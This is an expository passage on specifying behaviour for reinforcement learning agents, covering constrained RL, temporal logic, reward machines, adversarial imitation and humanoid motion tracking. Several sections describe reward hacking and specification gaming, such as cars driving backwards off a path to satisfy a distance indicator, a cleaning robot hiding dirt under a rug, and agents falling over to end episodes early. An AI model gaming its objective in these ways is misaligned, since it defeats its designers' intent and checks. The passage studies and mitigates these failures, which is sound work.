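However, unmet requirements now reduce the weight of the main reward. If five parameters are each 2 above $a_0$, the main reward has a weight of $1/(1+5e^2)$, or less than 3%. In the arena, agents given any one of the five limits met it and solved the task within three million steps. With all five limits and ten million steps, the agent met every limit but did not learn to reach the goal. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) report on their project page that it stood still in most episodes. They suggest that the requirements interfere with each other. For example, an agent can cross lava by jumping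 over it, but it is less likely to discover this if it has already learned to jump rarely.

Standing still satisfies the constraints as written, so the researchers added reaching the goal as a sixth constraint, to be met in at least 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to reach the goal while meeting the other constraints. It learned faster still with a "bootstrap constraint", which gives the main reward either its own weight or the success constraint's weight, whichever is larger. In the example above, with the sixth parameter also 2 above $a_0$, this raises the main reward's weight from about 2% to 16%. The main reward includes a small bonus for each bit of progress, so the agent gets useful feedback long before it first reaches the goal.

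The same method worked in OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, hills and 50 pads that launch the agent into the air. The agent learned to complete the task while satisfying four constraints, including a limit of 0.1% on lava, in up to 50 million steps. The required success rate was a lower 80%. Both environments are simulated navigation tasks of the kind a game studio might use, with events that a program can detect exactly. In his thesis, Roy acknowledges that some aspects of behaviour may not fit an indicator and that adapting the weights lengthens training, but he argues that designers save more time by needing fewer attempts.

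### A trot made of limits

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, applied constraints to legged robots. Their reward has only three terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints do the rest. Some limit how often something happens, like those of Roy and colleagues, and others limit the average of a physical quantity. These are the main ones for a trot on one of their larger quadrupeds:

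| Requirement | Cost at each step | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Feet follow the trot's rhythm | 1/4 for each foot wrongly on or off the ground | 0.25 |
| Only the feet touch the ground | 1 for any other contact | 0.025 |
| Trunk stays level and at a normal height | 1 if outside the allowed range | 0.025 |
| Joints stay within their range | 1/12 for each joint outside it | 0.025 |
| Feet do not slide | Average speed of the feet in contact | 0.2 m/s |
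| Feet lift properly | Peak height of each foot's swing, averaged over the legs | At least 0.07 m |

The robot that stands still collected half the reward for foot contacts under the weighted sum. With the constraint, its rhythm cost is 0.5, twice the limit, and using less torque cannot offset the violation.

The robot that drags its hind legs is harder to exclude. If its front feet keep perfect time and its hind feet never leave the ground, one hind foot is wrong at every moment, for a cost of 0.25, which meets the limit. The sliding constraint excludes it when it moves at 0.5 metres per second, because two feet slide at that speed while one front foot is planted, an average of 0.33. But at 0.3 metres per second the average is only 0.2, which is allowed. The robot also meets the lifting constraint if its front feet rise 14 centimetres, since the average over four legs is then 7. A designer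 could exclude this gait with a separate limit for each leg.

The six quadrupeds that Kim and colleagues trained had rhythm costs between 0.13 and 0.17, well inside the limit. Between robots, the researchers retuned only one of the three reward weights, though they also adjusted several limits to suit each robot's size and shape. To turn the trot into a bound, in which the front legs move together and then the hind legs, they changed only the timing offsets of the four legs. Two of the robots walked outdoors on slopes, leaves and loose planks.

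Kim and colleagues avoided Lagrange multipliers, which they describe as sensitive to their starting values and often unstable. Instead, they add the term $\log(d_k - J_{C_k})/t$ to the objective for each constraint, where $d_k$ is the limit and $J_{C_k}$ is the current cost. The term is nearly flat when the cost is well inside the limit and drops steeply as the cost approaches it. An untrained robot starts outside most limits, where the logarithm is undefined, so the method temporarily sets each limit a small margin above the current cost and tightens it as the robot improves. The method has its own settings to choose, including $t$ and the size of this margin. When the researchers raised either one tenfold, the robot ended with an average unwanted body motion of about 0.45 against a limit of 0.35. With either at a tenth of its usual value, the robot stayed within the limit.

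Other methods for legged robots differ mainly in what happens when the robot breaks a limit. *CaT* (2024) ends the episode with some probability, so the robot loses its future rewards. Enforcing the limits too strictly made learning fail completely, because an untrained robot breaks some limit before it can learn anything. With probabilistic termination, a real robot climbed over the obstacles of a parkour course. The researchers also moved the velocity command from the reward into the constraints, and the robot still learned. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps penalty terms for undesired behaviour but adapts their weights.

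### When the algorithm rescales the rewards

Researchers have also added constraints to the algorithms that developers use to fine-tune large language models. One of these algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this division can cancel the effect of the multipliers.

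If the algorithm combines the reward and the costs into one score before rescaling, the effective weight of constraint $k$ is $\lambda_k \sigma_k / \sigma_S$, where $\lambda_k$ is its multiplier, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of its cost within the group, and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined score. An indicator that is 1 in half the attempts has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that is 1 in 1% of them has about 0.1. With equal multipliers, the common violation therefore counts five times as much as the rare one. Changing one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, and with it the effective weights of the reward and the other constraints. Girgis and colleagues therefore rescale the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

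They tested this on a driving benchmark, with a model that plans a path from camera images. The constraints required the model to avoid causing a collision, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which the model complied, then the benchmark's overall score.

| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Direction | Overall score |
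|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.651 |
| Reward of zero after any violation | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.612 |
| Constraints, combined before rescaling | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.987 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, rescaled separately | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.774 |

Constraints improved the driving, and separate rescaling improved it further. But the best version left the drivable area in 7% of scenes, against a target of 1%. On harder synthetic scenes, compliance with the three constraints was only 83% to 90%, and an older constrained algorithm, which trains a second network to estimate future rewards and costs, scored slightly higher overall. A limit in a constrained method is a training target, so the designer still has to check whether the policy meets it.

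### Rules about order and history

A trot requires the feet to lift in a certain order, and a limit on the share of wrongly placed feet captures this only because Kim and colleagues gave the robot a clock. Temporal logic expresses the order directly. It adds operators to ordinary logic, chiefly $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually". Let $A$ mean that the front-left and rear-right feet are in the air and the other two are on the ground, and let $B$ mean the opposite. The alternation in a trot is then

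$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,A \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,B$$

At every moment, $A$ will happen again at some later time, and so will $B$.

To train on such a rule, a designer can turn it into a reward machine, a small automaton that records progress and determines the reward at each step. The trot needs two states, one for waiting for $A$ and one for waiting for $B$:

| Current state | What the feet do | Next state | Reward |
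|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for $A$ | $A$ | Waiting for $B$ | Bonus |
| Waiting for $A$ | Anything else | Waiting for $A$ | Ordinary walking reward |
| Waiting for $B$ | $B$ | Waiting for $A$ | Bonus |
| Waiting for $B$ | Anything else | Waiting for $B$ | Ordinary walking reward |

The policy takes the machine's state as input along with the robot's sensor readings. This state supplies the one bit of memory that makes the reward Markov. When all four feet are on the ground, it indicates which pair to lift next.

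DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, trained a simulated Unitree A1 with this machine. To specify a pace or a bound, they only had to change which feet appear in $A$ and $B$. A foot had to rise at least 5 centimetres to count as lifted. Over five training runs per gait, the robot switched between the two poses more often than robots trained on the same reward without the machine's memory. For the pace, however, telling the policy which feet were in the air was enough.

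The robot did not travel as far as it could have, and DeFazio and Zhang describe the trade-off between gait and speed as unavoidable. The formula has no weights, but the reward built from it does, and those weights probably contributed to the trade-off. The ordinary reward for a step is the distance covered minus an energy penalty, and the bonus for a change of pose is about 10,000 times that distance. One change of pose therefore earns more than 10,000 ordinary steps at the same speed, and an episode lasts only 100 steps.

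The formula also leaves out the timing. A robot that lifts one pair of feet, waits ten seconds and lifts the other satisfies it. Signal temporal logic adds time windows and numerical thresholds, along with a measure of how well a run satisfies a rule, known as its robustness. For the rule "over the last 30 steps, speed stays within 0.1 of 0.5 metres per second", the robustness is

$$\rho = \min_{t}\big(0.1 - |v_t - 0.5|\big)$$

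where $t$ runs over those 30 steps. If the largest error is 0.04, the robustness is 0.06 and the robot satisfies the rule with some margin. If a single step reaches 0.65 metres per second, it is −0.05, whatever happens on the other 29. Unlike a plain yes or no, this tells the algorithm whether a failing robot is getting closer.

In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) built a reward this way for a simulated quadruped that should walk, trot or bound depending on the commanded speed. Their rules for the trot limit the timing error between diagonal legs and require the robot to have spent at least a set share of the last 0.6 seconds on exactly two feet. A strict minimum over the rules' scores would reflect only one rule at a time, so they use a smooth version that also gives some weight to the others. They report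 that the robot followed speed commands reliably and kept to the intended gaits much more consistently than with hand-written rewards. A designer can also check which rule a bad run broke.

Atasever and colleagues still set weights by hand, but only four. They group the rules into safety, tracking and gait, squash each group's robustness to between −1 and 1, and add the results with weights between 1.0 and 1.3, along with a penalty for effort. They took the thresholds from 50 recorded runs per gait by specialised controllers, which had learned from a hand-designed reward.

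A more serious problem with rules that have no time limit is that a finite training run may not show whether a policy satisfies them. Take $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{fall}$, "never fall", and two gaits, one that never falls and one that has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling at each step. Over an endless run, the second gait is certain to break the rule. But over 98 million steps, the length of the training run for the trot by Sadikoglu and colleagues, there is about a 90% chance that it never falls and the two gaits show no difference. However long the training run, the chance of falling at each step could be small enough that the run would probably not include a fall. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a nearly optimal policy for this rule after a fixed number of steps in every environment. For $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,A$, no finite run can show whether the rule is satisfied, because $A$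 might keep happening after the run ends or never happen again.

A time limit removes the difficulty. The two gaits' chances of meeting the requirement "no fall in the next 1,000 steps" differ by about one in a million, so a designer loses little by confusing them. The reward machine instead avoids the problem by rewarding each change of pose in an episode of fixed length. Training then maximises the discounted rewards, which is a proxy for satisfying the formula.

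### Reward hacking under constraints

Roy argues that constraints reduce the risk of exploitative behaviour, because they make the designer specify the task more thoroughly and because an agent that only has to meet a target has less reason to push it to an extreme. Some of the evidence supports him. Girgis and colleagues trained language models on school mathematics problems, where a program can check answers exactly. They rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint. Their largest model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, using 257 tokens (word fragments) on average. GDPO, a method that combines the same signals without enforcing limits, cut the average to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% of the answers were correct.

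Where the check is less exact, the policy can exploit the indicator. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars* describes a summer project at the game company Ubisoft in which Brodeur used the method of Roy and colleagues to train cars to follow a path at a target speed. After a few hours, the cars were turning round at the start and driving away at the right speed. The indicator for being on the path measured only the sideways distance from it, and driving straight off behind the starting point kept that distance small. Every measured rate was within its limit, so Brodeur could discover the fault only by watching the cars. Adding a constraint on progress along the path fixed it.

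An average can also hide rare or concentrated failures. Kim and colleagues limit contact between the ground and any part of the body other than the feet to 2.5% of steps. A robot could meet this limit by brushing the ground for a quarter of a second in every ten seconds, or by spending one run in 40 lying on its side. Their joint constraint averages over twelve joints as well as over time, so a single joint could be out of range 30% of the time if the others never were. Brodeur's speed constraints have a similar weakness. A car is almost never at exactly the target speed, so he limits the time below it and the time above it separately, with limits that add up to more than 100%. If each limit is 60%, a car that stands still half the time and drives at twice the target speed the other half meets both. These failures would show up in the worst run, the worst joint or a plot of speed over time,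 but not in the overall rate.

A policy may not stay well below a limit. In a gridworld test by Girgis and colleagues, the rates of stepping in lava and running low on battery rose towards their 1% limits during training, because the agent used whatever violations the limits allowed. A designer should therefore set the limit at a rate that would be acceptable in use, even if early policies stay well below it.

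Requirements that the designer leaves out remain unprotected. In the driving experiment, the average distance between the model's path and a human driver's grew from 2.54 to 3.36 metres, and no constraint covered this distance. Driving differently from a person isn't necessarily worse, but something that matters could change in the same way. Compliance rates would not show such a change, so the designer has to record quantities outside the specification and compare them before and after training. The hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies to the permitted policies if the constraints leave some room in every direction.

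Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a way to stop a cleaning robot from hiding dirt under a rug, a known exploit. The robot has to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt also earns reward. An agent trained on the sensor alone covered two squares and delivered nothing. Osei then added a penalty of 1 for each use of the rug and 1 for still holding dirt at the end. With these penalties given a weight of 2, covering a square gains 1 and loses 2. The new agent never used the rug and delivered two pieces.

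In this gridworld, the dirt that disappears from the sensor's view equals the dirt delivered plus the total cost. If a program stops the robot once the cost in an episode reaches a cap of $K$, the dirt delivered in every episode is at least the sensor's count of removed dirt minus $K$. A limit on the average cost gives this guarantee only on average. With an average of 0.1, the robot could still hide dirt in one episode out of ten. Both guarantees only compare the dirt delivered with the sensor's count, so a robot that does nothing satisfies them.

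However, Osei's experiment used a fixed penalty, which is ordinary reward engineering, instead of a cap. It covered a single layout, and only the second agent saw demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. These demonstrations probably account for much of the improvement, because in an earlier version they dropped out of the agent's memory partway through and its performance fell back towards that of the first agent. The paper also reports that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but the agent had a total cost of 1 and never used the rug, so it must have ended the episode still holding a piece. Above all, Osei could write an exact cost because she had built both exploits into the environment, whereas Brodeur found out which constraint was missing only after the cars had driven away.

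## Matching a target distribution or recorded motion

Some behaviour is easier to show than to describe in rules. Gamage, Ennis and Ross (2021), in *Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Virtual Character Animation Control*, give the example of a virtual character pointing at something. A formula can check that the index finger lines up with the target and that the arm then returns to rest, but very many arm movements pass this check and few look human. Gamage et al. therefore had the character learn from motion clips.

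The designer supplies examples of the states the policy should visit, either drawn by hand or taken from a recording. Training then reduces the divergence between the distribution of these examples and the distribution of states the policy visits. A divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward function that a demonstrator seems to be maximising and then trains a policy on it. Different reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every behaviour optimal. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon showed in 2016 that one form of inverse reinforcement learning, followed by training a policy on the resulting reward, leads to the same policy as matching the demonstrator's visitation distribution directly. Their method,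 generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy without first searching for the demonstrator's reward.

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. A small error can take the network into a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) compared cloning with AIRL, a close relative of GAIL. With four demonstrations of the half-cheetah task, cloning scored −62 and AIRL scored 8,043. However, they kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, as is usual. According to Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, cloning is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete. Cloning also needs the demonstrator's actions,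 so it can't learn from a recording of a trotting dog, which shows the positions of the dog's legs but doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to move the same way.

### A classifier as the reward

Let $p(s)$ be the target distribution and $d_\pi(s)$ the policy's visitation distribution. The designer has samples from both but no formula for either. The solution is to train a discriminator $D(s)$, which estimates the probability that a state came from the target, on equal numbers of samples from the two. For each state, the training objective is to maximise

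$$p(s)\log D(s) + d_\pi(s)\log\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/D = d_\pi/(1-D)$, so the best discriminator is

$$D(s) = \frac{p(s)}{p(s)+d_\pi(s)}$$

Rearranging this gives the ratio of the two distributions, which nobody could compute directly:

$$\log D(s) - \log\big(1-D(s)\big) = \log p(s) - \log d_\pi(s)$$

AIRL uses this quantity as the reward. Its average over the states that the policy visits is

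$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\log p(s) - \log d_\pi(s)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi \,\|\, p)$$

which is minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training alternates between updating the discriminator on fresh samples and updating the policy on the new rewards. GAIL trains the discriminator in the same way but uses $\log D$ or $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, and it minimises a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

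| $D$ | How often the target visits the state | $\log D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A quarter as often as the policy | −1.61 | 0.22 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | Equally often | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Four times as often | −0.22 | 1.61 | 1.39 |

The policy too rarely visits a state where $D = 0.8$. The AIRL form gives a reward of 1.39 for going there, while $\log D$ still gives a small penalty (a reward of −0.22).

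This reward changes during training, unlike a hand-written one. The reward for a state falls as the policy visits it more often, so the method can train a policy to spend half its time in each of two poses. A fixed Markov reward can at best make every split between them equally good. But once the policy matches the target, $D$ is 0.5 and the AIRL reward is zero everywhere, so the designer has no reward to reuse on another robot.

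### When ending the episode pays

The reward $\log D$ is always negative, so, as with a negative hand-written reward, an agent can get a higher return by ending the episode early. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that imitates its target perfectly, so that $D = 0.5$ at every step, gets a return of about −69 over 1,000 steps. A robot that moves much less convincingly, with $D = 0.2$, but ends the episode by falling over after 20 steps gets about −29. Falling over is therefore the better policy as long as the discriminator doesn't change.

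Rewards that are always positive cause the opposite problem. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another policy goes from 2 back to 1 once before reaching the goal. The best discriminator gives 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 0 for the step back, and 2/3 for the step to the goal. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, these steps earn 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's return is 1.78 and the detour's is 2.44, because the step back has no penalty and lets the agent collect the 0.69 twice.

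Gu and colleagues add a positive constant to the reward as a bonus for staying alive. With a constant of 1, the perfect imitator above scores about 31 and the toppling robot scores −11. The bonus suits walking, but not tasks that the agent should finish quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends rewards that can be positive or negative. The AIRL reward can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy, so agents often learn to end the episode early.

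Their own solution treats the end of an episode as one more state for the discriminator to score. If the demonstrator's episodes end at the goal, ending there earns a good reward, and if the demonstrator never falls, ending in a fall earns a bad one. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the drawback that the designer has to modify the environment so that episodes continue in this extra state.

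### Drawing the trot by hand

To sketch the trot, a designer could choose forward velocity and the four foot contacts as the feature function. The velocities could follow a narrow bell curve around 0.5 metres per second, and the contacts could follow the shares below. The AIRL rewards are for a robot that still spends most of its time standing.

| Feet | Target | Robot | $D$ | AIRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
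| Front-left and rear-right in the air | 45% | 5% | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Front-right and rear-left in the air | 45% | 5% | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| All four on the ground | 10% | 90% | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The designer sets no weights between terms, and standing still is now clearly worse than lifting either pair of feet. The sketch also rules out dragging the hind legs. Having one front foot in the air and both hind feet down never occurs in the target, so $D$ is close to zero for that position. The constraint of Kim and colleagues, which averaged errors over the four legs, allowed this gait.

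The designer has to draw the contacts of all the feet jointly, though. Separate sketches would only require each foot to be in the air 45% of the time, and a pace, which lifts both feet on one side together, meets that requirement as well as a trot does.

Like the temporal-logic formula for the trot, even the joint sketch leaves out timing, so a robot can match it by holding up each pair of feet for ten seconds at a time. The designer can fix this by giving the discriminator pairs of consecutive states, which show when the robot changes feet. At fifty steps a second, a robot that changes feet every quarter of a second does so on about one step in twelve, while a robot that waits ten seconds does so on one step in 500.

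The method needs only samples from the target distribution, which a short script can generate, so no expert has to perform the behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm to trace a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. They also drew lines and points in space to guide the arm through a pushing task. The arm did much worse at pushing than one trained with standard algorithms on the task's own reward, so such a target may be a poor substitute where a good reward already exists.

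### How closely policies match a sketch

Because the discriminator's reward keeps changing, a rising reward does not mean that the policy is getting closer to the target. Gu and colleagues therefore measured the match with the energy distance between the policy's samples $x$ and the target's samples $y$:

$$d = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert$$

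Here $x'$ and $y'$ are further independent samples from the policy and the target. Suppose the target is to move at 2 metres per second half the time and at −2 the other half. A robot that matches this target has a distance of 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. A robot that always moves at 2 has a distance of 4 − 0 − 2 = 2, and so does a robot that stands still. Because the measure gives the same score for reaching one of the two peaks as for reaching neither, a designer should also plot the distribution.

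Gu and colleagues tested the rewards from AIRL, GAIL (in the $\log D$ form) and a variant they call GAIL2, along with a fixed reward, $\log p(s)$, which leaves out the policy's own distribution. The simulated bodies were a half-cheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and the features were their horizontal velocities. The table gives the average energy distance over ten training runs (lower is better) and the spread between runs.

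| Body | AIRL | GAIL | GAIL2 | Fixed reward $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.45 ± 0.84 | 0.52 ± 0.64 | 2.49 ± 0.36 | 2.61 ± 0.42 |
| Ant | 2.59 ± 1.19 | 0.80 ± 0.46 | 2.90 ± 0.95 | 1.83 ± 0.57 |
| Humanoid | 1.12 ± 0.21 | 1.79 ± 0.41 | 1.47 ± 0.53 | 2.04 ± 0.97 |

GAIL came closest to the target for the half-cheetah and the ant, and AIRL came closest for the humanoid, so a designer can't pick the reward in advance. The fixed reward did worst on the half-cheetah and the humanoid but beat AIRL on the ant. The best policy under the fixed reward is to stay at the highest point of the target, because the reward for a state doesn't fall once the policy visits it often enough.

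For the ant, the target distribution had two peaks in the plane of horizontal velocities, and the ant learned to match it by hopping. The target specified only the trunk's horizontal velocity, so any gait that produced those velocities was equally good. A designer who wanted the ant to walk would have to add foot contacts or joint angles to the features.

### Following a recording frame by frame

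A recording fills in these details, because it includes the position of every joint. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters on clips of about half a second to five seconds. The method uses no discriminator. A clock tells the policy how far through the clip it should be, and the reward compares the character with the corresponding frame:

$$r^{I} = 0.65\,r^{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r^{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r^{\text{hands, feet}} + 0.1\,r^{\text{centre of mass}}$$

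Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. For the hands and feet, the term is $e^{-40E}$, where $E$ is the sum of the squared distances in metres.

For the trot, suppose that a hind foot stays on the ground when the clip shows it 7 centimetres up. The foot term drops from 1 to 0.82, which lowers the total reward by less than 0.03. If the hip and knee are also 0.3 radians away from the clip, the pose term lowers the reward by about another 0.20. Nearly all of the incentive to lift the foot therefore comes from the joint angles, and reducing the weight on pose could make the robot drag its feet again. The designer no longer has to describe the gait in words or formulas, but still decides which errors matter.

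Two changes to the episodes were crucial for difficult moves. Each episode starts at a random frame of the clip, so a character learning a backflip sometimes begins in mid-air and discovers that landing earns reward before it has learned to jump. Episodes also end when the torso or head touches the ground. Otherwise, much of the early data would come from a fallen character struggling to get up. Walking reached 98.5% of the highest possible return after about 61 million simulated steps. A backflip reached 73% after 72 million steps, while a front flip reached only 49%.

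*DeepMimic* also combined the imitation reward with a task reward, at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows how often the character hit its target.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

A simulated character trained only to imitate a recorded baseball pitch almost always missed the target, because the recording shows the movement but not where the ball should go. A character trained only to hit the target did so most often, but it ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. Training with both rewards made the character throw, though it hit the target less often than with the task reward alone.

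### Matching a style

Tracking one clip ties the character to that clip's timing. *AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, instead trains a discriminator to distinguish pairs of consecutive frames in a motion dataset from pairs the character produces. The character receives a style reward for frames that look real, whichever clip they resemble. The designer adds a separate task reward, and the two rewards had equal weight in every experiment with a task.

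To make training more stable, the method replaces the logarithms with squared errors. The discriminator aims for a score of 1 on recorded motion and −1 on the character's, and the style reward is

$$r^{S} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

A score of 1 gives the full reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. An added gradient penalty stops the discriminator's output from changing sharply around the recorded data. Without it, the character's performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motions had visible flaws. Gu and colleagues found that a similar penalty made little difference, perhaps because their discriminators took only one or two velocities as input instead of data on a whole body.

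The largest dataset held 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running by eight people. Given a target speed, the character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, although no reward term specified a gait. In another test, with separate clips of walking and punching, the character learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

A simulated dog learned to trot from a 0.52-second clip. Its joints were an average of 2.6 centimetres from their recorded positions, compared with 1.9 centimetres for a dog that tracked the clip frame by frame. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a real quadruped robot. A few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd replaced the usual long list of reward terms, and the robot learned energy-efficient gaits with natural transitions between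 them.

To get the Go2 to trot this way, the designer would first retarget a dog's trot, converting the dog's movements into angles for the robot's twelve joints. The style reward would then encourage the dog's gait, and a task reward would encourage a speed of 0.5 metres per second. The two may conflict because the discriminator in *AMP* takes the body's speed as an input. If the dog in the clip trots at 1.5 metres per second, the discriminator will classify a robot trotting at 0.5 as fake. The designer could slow the clip down, add slower clips or remove speed from the discriminator's features.

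### Humanoid tracking at scale

The largest recent systems have gone back to tracking. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, on 611 hours of motion capture. Training took seven days on 128 graphics processors. In simulation, the policy completed 98.5% of 7,016 clips of motion types absent from its training data. On the real robot, it completed 123 of 124 clips. Another tracker, BeyondMimic, completed 82.0% of the simulated clips, but it was trained on a different, much smaller dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

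These success rates use a lenient test. A run fails only if the pelvis, a hand or a foot is more than 25 centimetres too high or too low, so a robot that drifts sideways across the room passes as long as the heights are right. The average joint error is more informative. For the same 124 clips, it was 22 millimetres in simulation and 26 on the real robot. For the feet, it rose from 29 millimetres in simulation to 54 on the real robot.

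Luo and colleagues present tracking as a way to avoid manual reward engineering, yet their reward has twelve weighted terms. Seven compare the robot with the recording, with weights from 0.5 for the position of the pelvis to 2.0 for the head, wrists and ankles. The other five are penalties:

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Joint beyond its limit | −10 |
| Jerky commands | −0.1 |
| Contact with anything but the ankles and wrists | −0.1 |
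| Shaking of the head and wrists | −0.005 |
| Acceleration of the ankle joints | −0.0000025 |

That is almost as many terms as some hand-written walking rewards have. But one set of weights worked for all 317,189 training clips, from dancing to sword fighting, whereas a hand-written reward covers one behaviour. They also argue that tracking handles a growing dataset better than a discriminator does. Every frame gives the policy an exact pose to match, while a discriminator has to cover an ever wider range of motion and its feedback becomes less informative.

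The evidence on how much data a tracker needs is mixed. *EGM* (2025) found that a small hand-picked dataset produced a more accurate policy than 27 hours of motion, which included dozens of nearly identical walks. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) removed duplicates, poor recordings and infeasible motions, and the remaining 3.5 hours were enough to train a general tracker. By contrast, Luo and colleagues saw steady gains as they increased the data from 4 million frames to 100 million. Their data covered 8,447 types of motion, and they kept the mix of types the same in the smaller subsets, so the extra frames probably added variety instead of repetition.

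Datasets have kept growing in 2026. *HiPHI* (2026) contains more than 600 hours of optical motion capture, including the objects people handle. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) mostly uses motion reconstructed from ordinary videos, which is more varied but contains errors, so it adds cleaner recordings. Training can also take much less compute than it did for SONIC. *Trust What Repeats* (2026) cites BlinkMimic, which trains a humanoid tracker in minutes on one graphics processor.

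### Ways that matching fails

A policy can match the chosen features and still miss the behaviour, as the hopping ant shows. Similarly, in *AMP*, a character learning a forward roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground when the discriminator received only the positions in two consecutive frames, without velocities. In principle the discriminator could have inferred the velocities from the two frames, but it did not do so well enough. Adding every available feature is risky because distributions are harder to compare in many dimensions. Gu and colleagues assume that the user picks a few features in which ordinary distance is meaningful.

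A recording also contains habits that the designer doesn't care about, and a discriminator can't separate them from the style. If the dog turns its head left in every clip, the discriminator will score a robot that looks straight ahead as less realistic. The clips can unintentionally limit speed. In the speed test of *AMP*, a character trained only on walking clips never ran and reached 46% of the highest possible task return, compared with 90% for the full set of gaits. A character trained only on running clips could not go slowly enough and reached 63%. Luo and colleagues recorded most actions with several performers and added a mirror image of every clip, which should weaken any one person's habits and any preference for one side but would not remove a habit that all the performers share.

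A different problem arises when demonstrations conflict, for example when half the demonstrators walk round an obstacle on the left and half on the right. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue that cloning and GAIL often blend the two, which here would mean walking into the obstacle. They recommend the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises states that the target never includes and so favours choosing one side. But for a two-peaked target like the ant's, a policy that settles on one peak has failed. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that policies trained with the forward KL divergence, which penalises missing any part of the target, imitated about as well as those trained with the reverse on four standard bodies. Their demonstrations did not contain conflicting behaviours, so the test doesn't show which divergence is better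 when demonstrations conflict.

A hand-drawn target may be physically impossible to match, in which case the policy learns a compromise that the designer didn't choose. For example, the ant can't switch between two velocities without passing through those in between. Recorded human motions can also be impossible to reproduce on a robot with different proportions or in a simulator without the right objects. Luo and colleagues started with about 700 hours of recordings and discarded motions that the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting.

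Processing can also make a feasible motion impossible. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) speeds up and slows down every clip to make its dataset about five times larger. This is mostly harmless for walking, but not for jumping, because gravity determines how high a jump of a given duration rises. A jump that lasts half a second rises about 31 centimetres. Played 25% faster, the clip shows the same rise in 0.4 seconds, but a real jump that short rises only about 20 centimetres, so no policy can track the clip exactly.

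The policy can also exploit how the discriminator assigns reward. Trained to imitate a front flip, the character in *AMP* tended to shuffle forwards instead. The style reward is never negative and a fall cuts off all later reward, so shuffling yields more reward than a failed flip. A tracking method can prevent this by ending the episode when the character strays too far from the current frame of the recording, but *AMP* does not match the character to a specific frame. With large and varied datasets, its characters also tended to imitate only a few of the motions, a failure called mode collapse.

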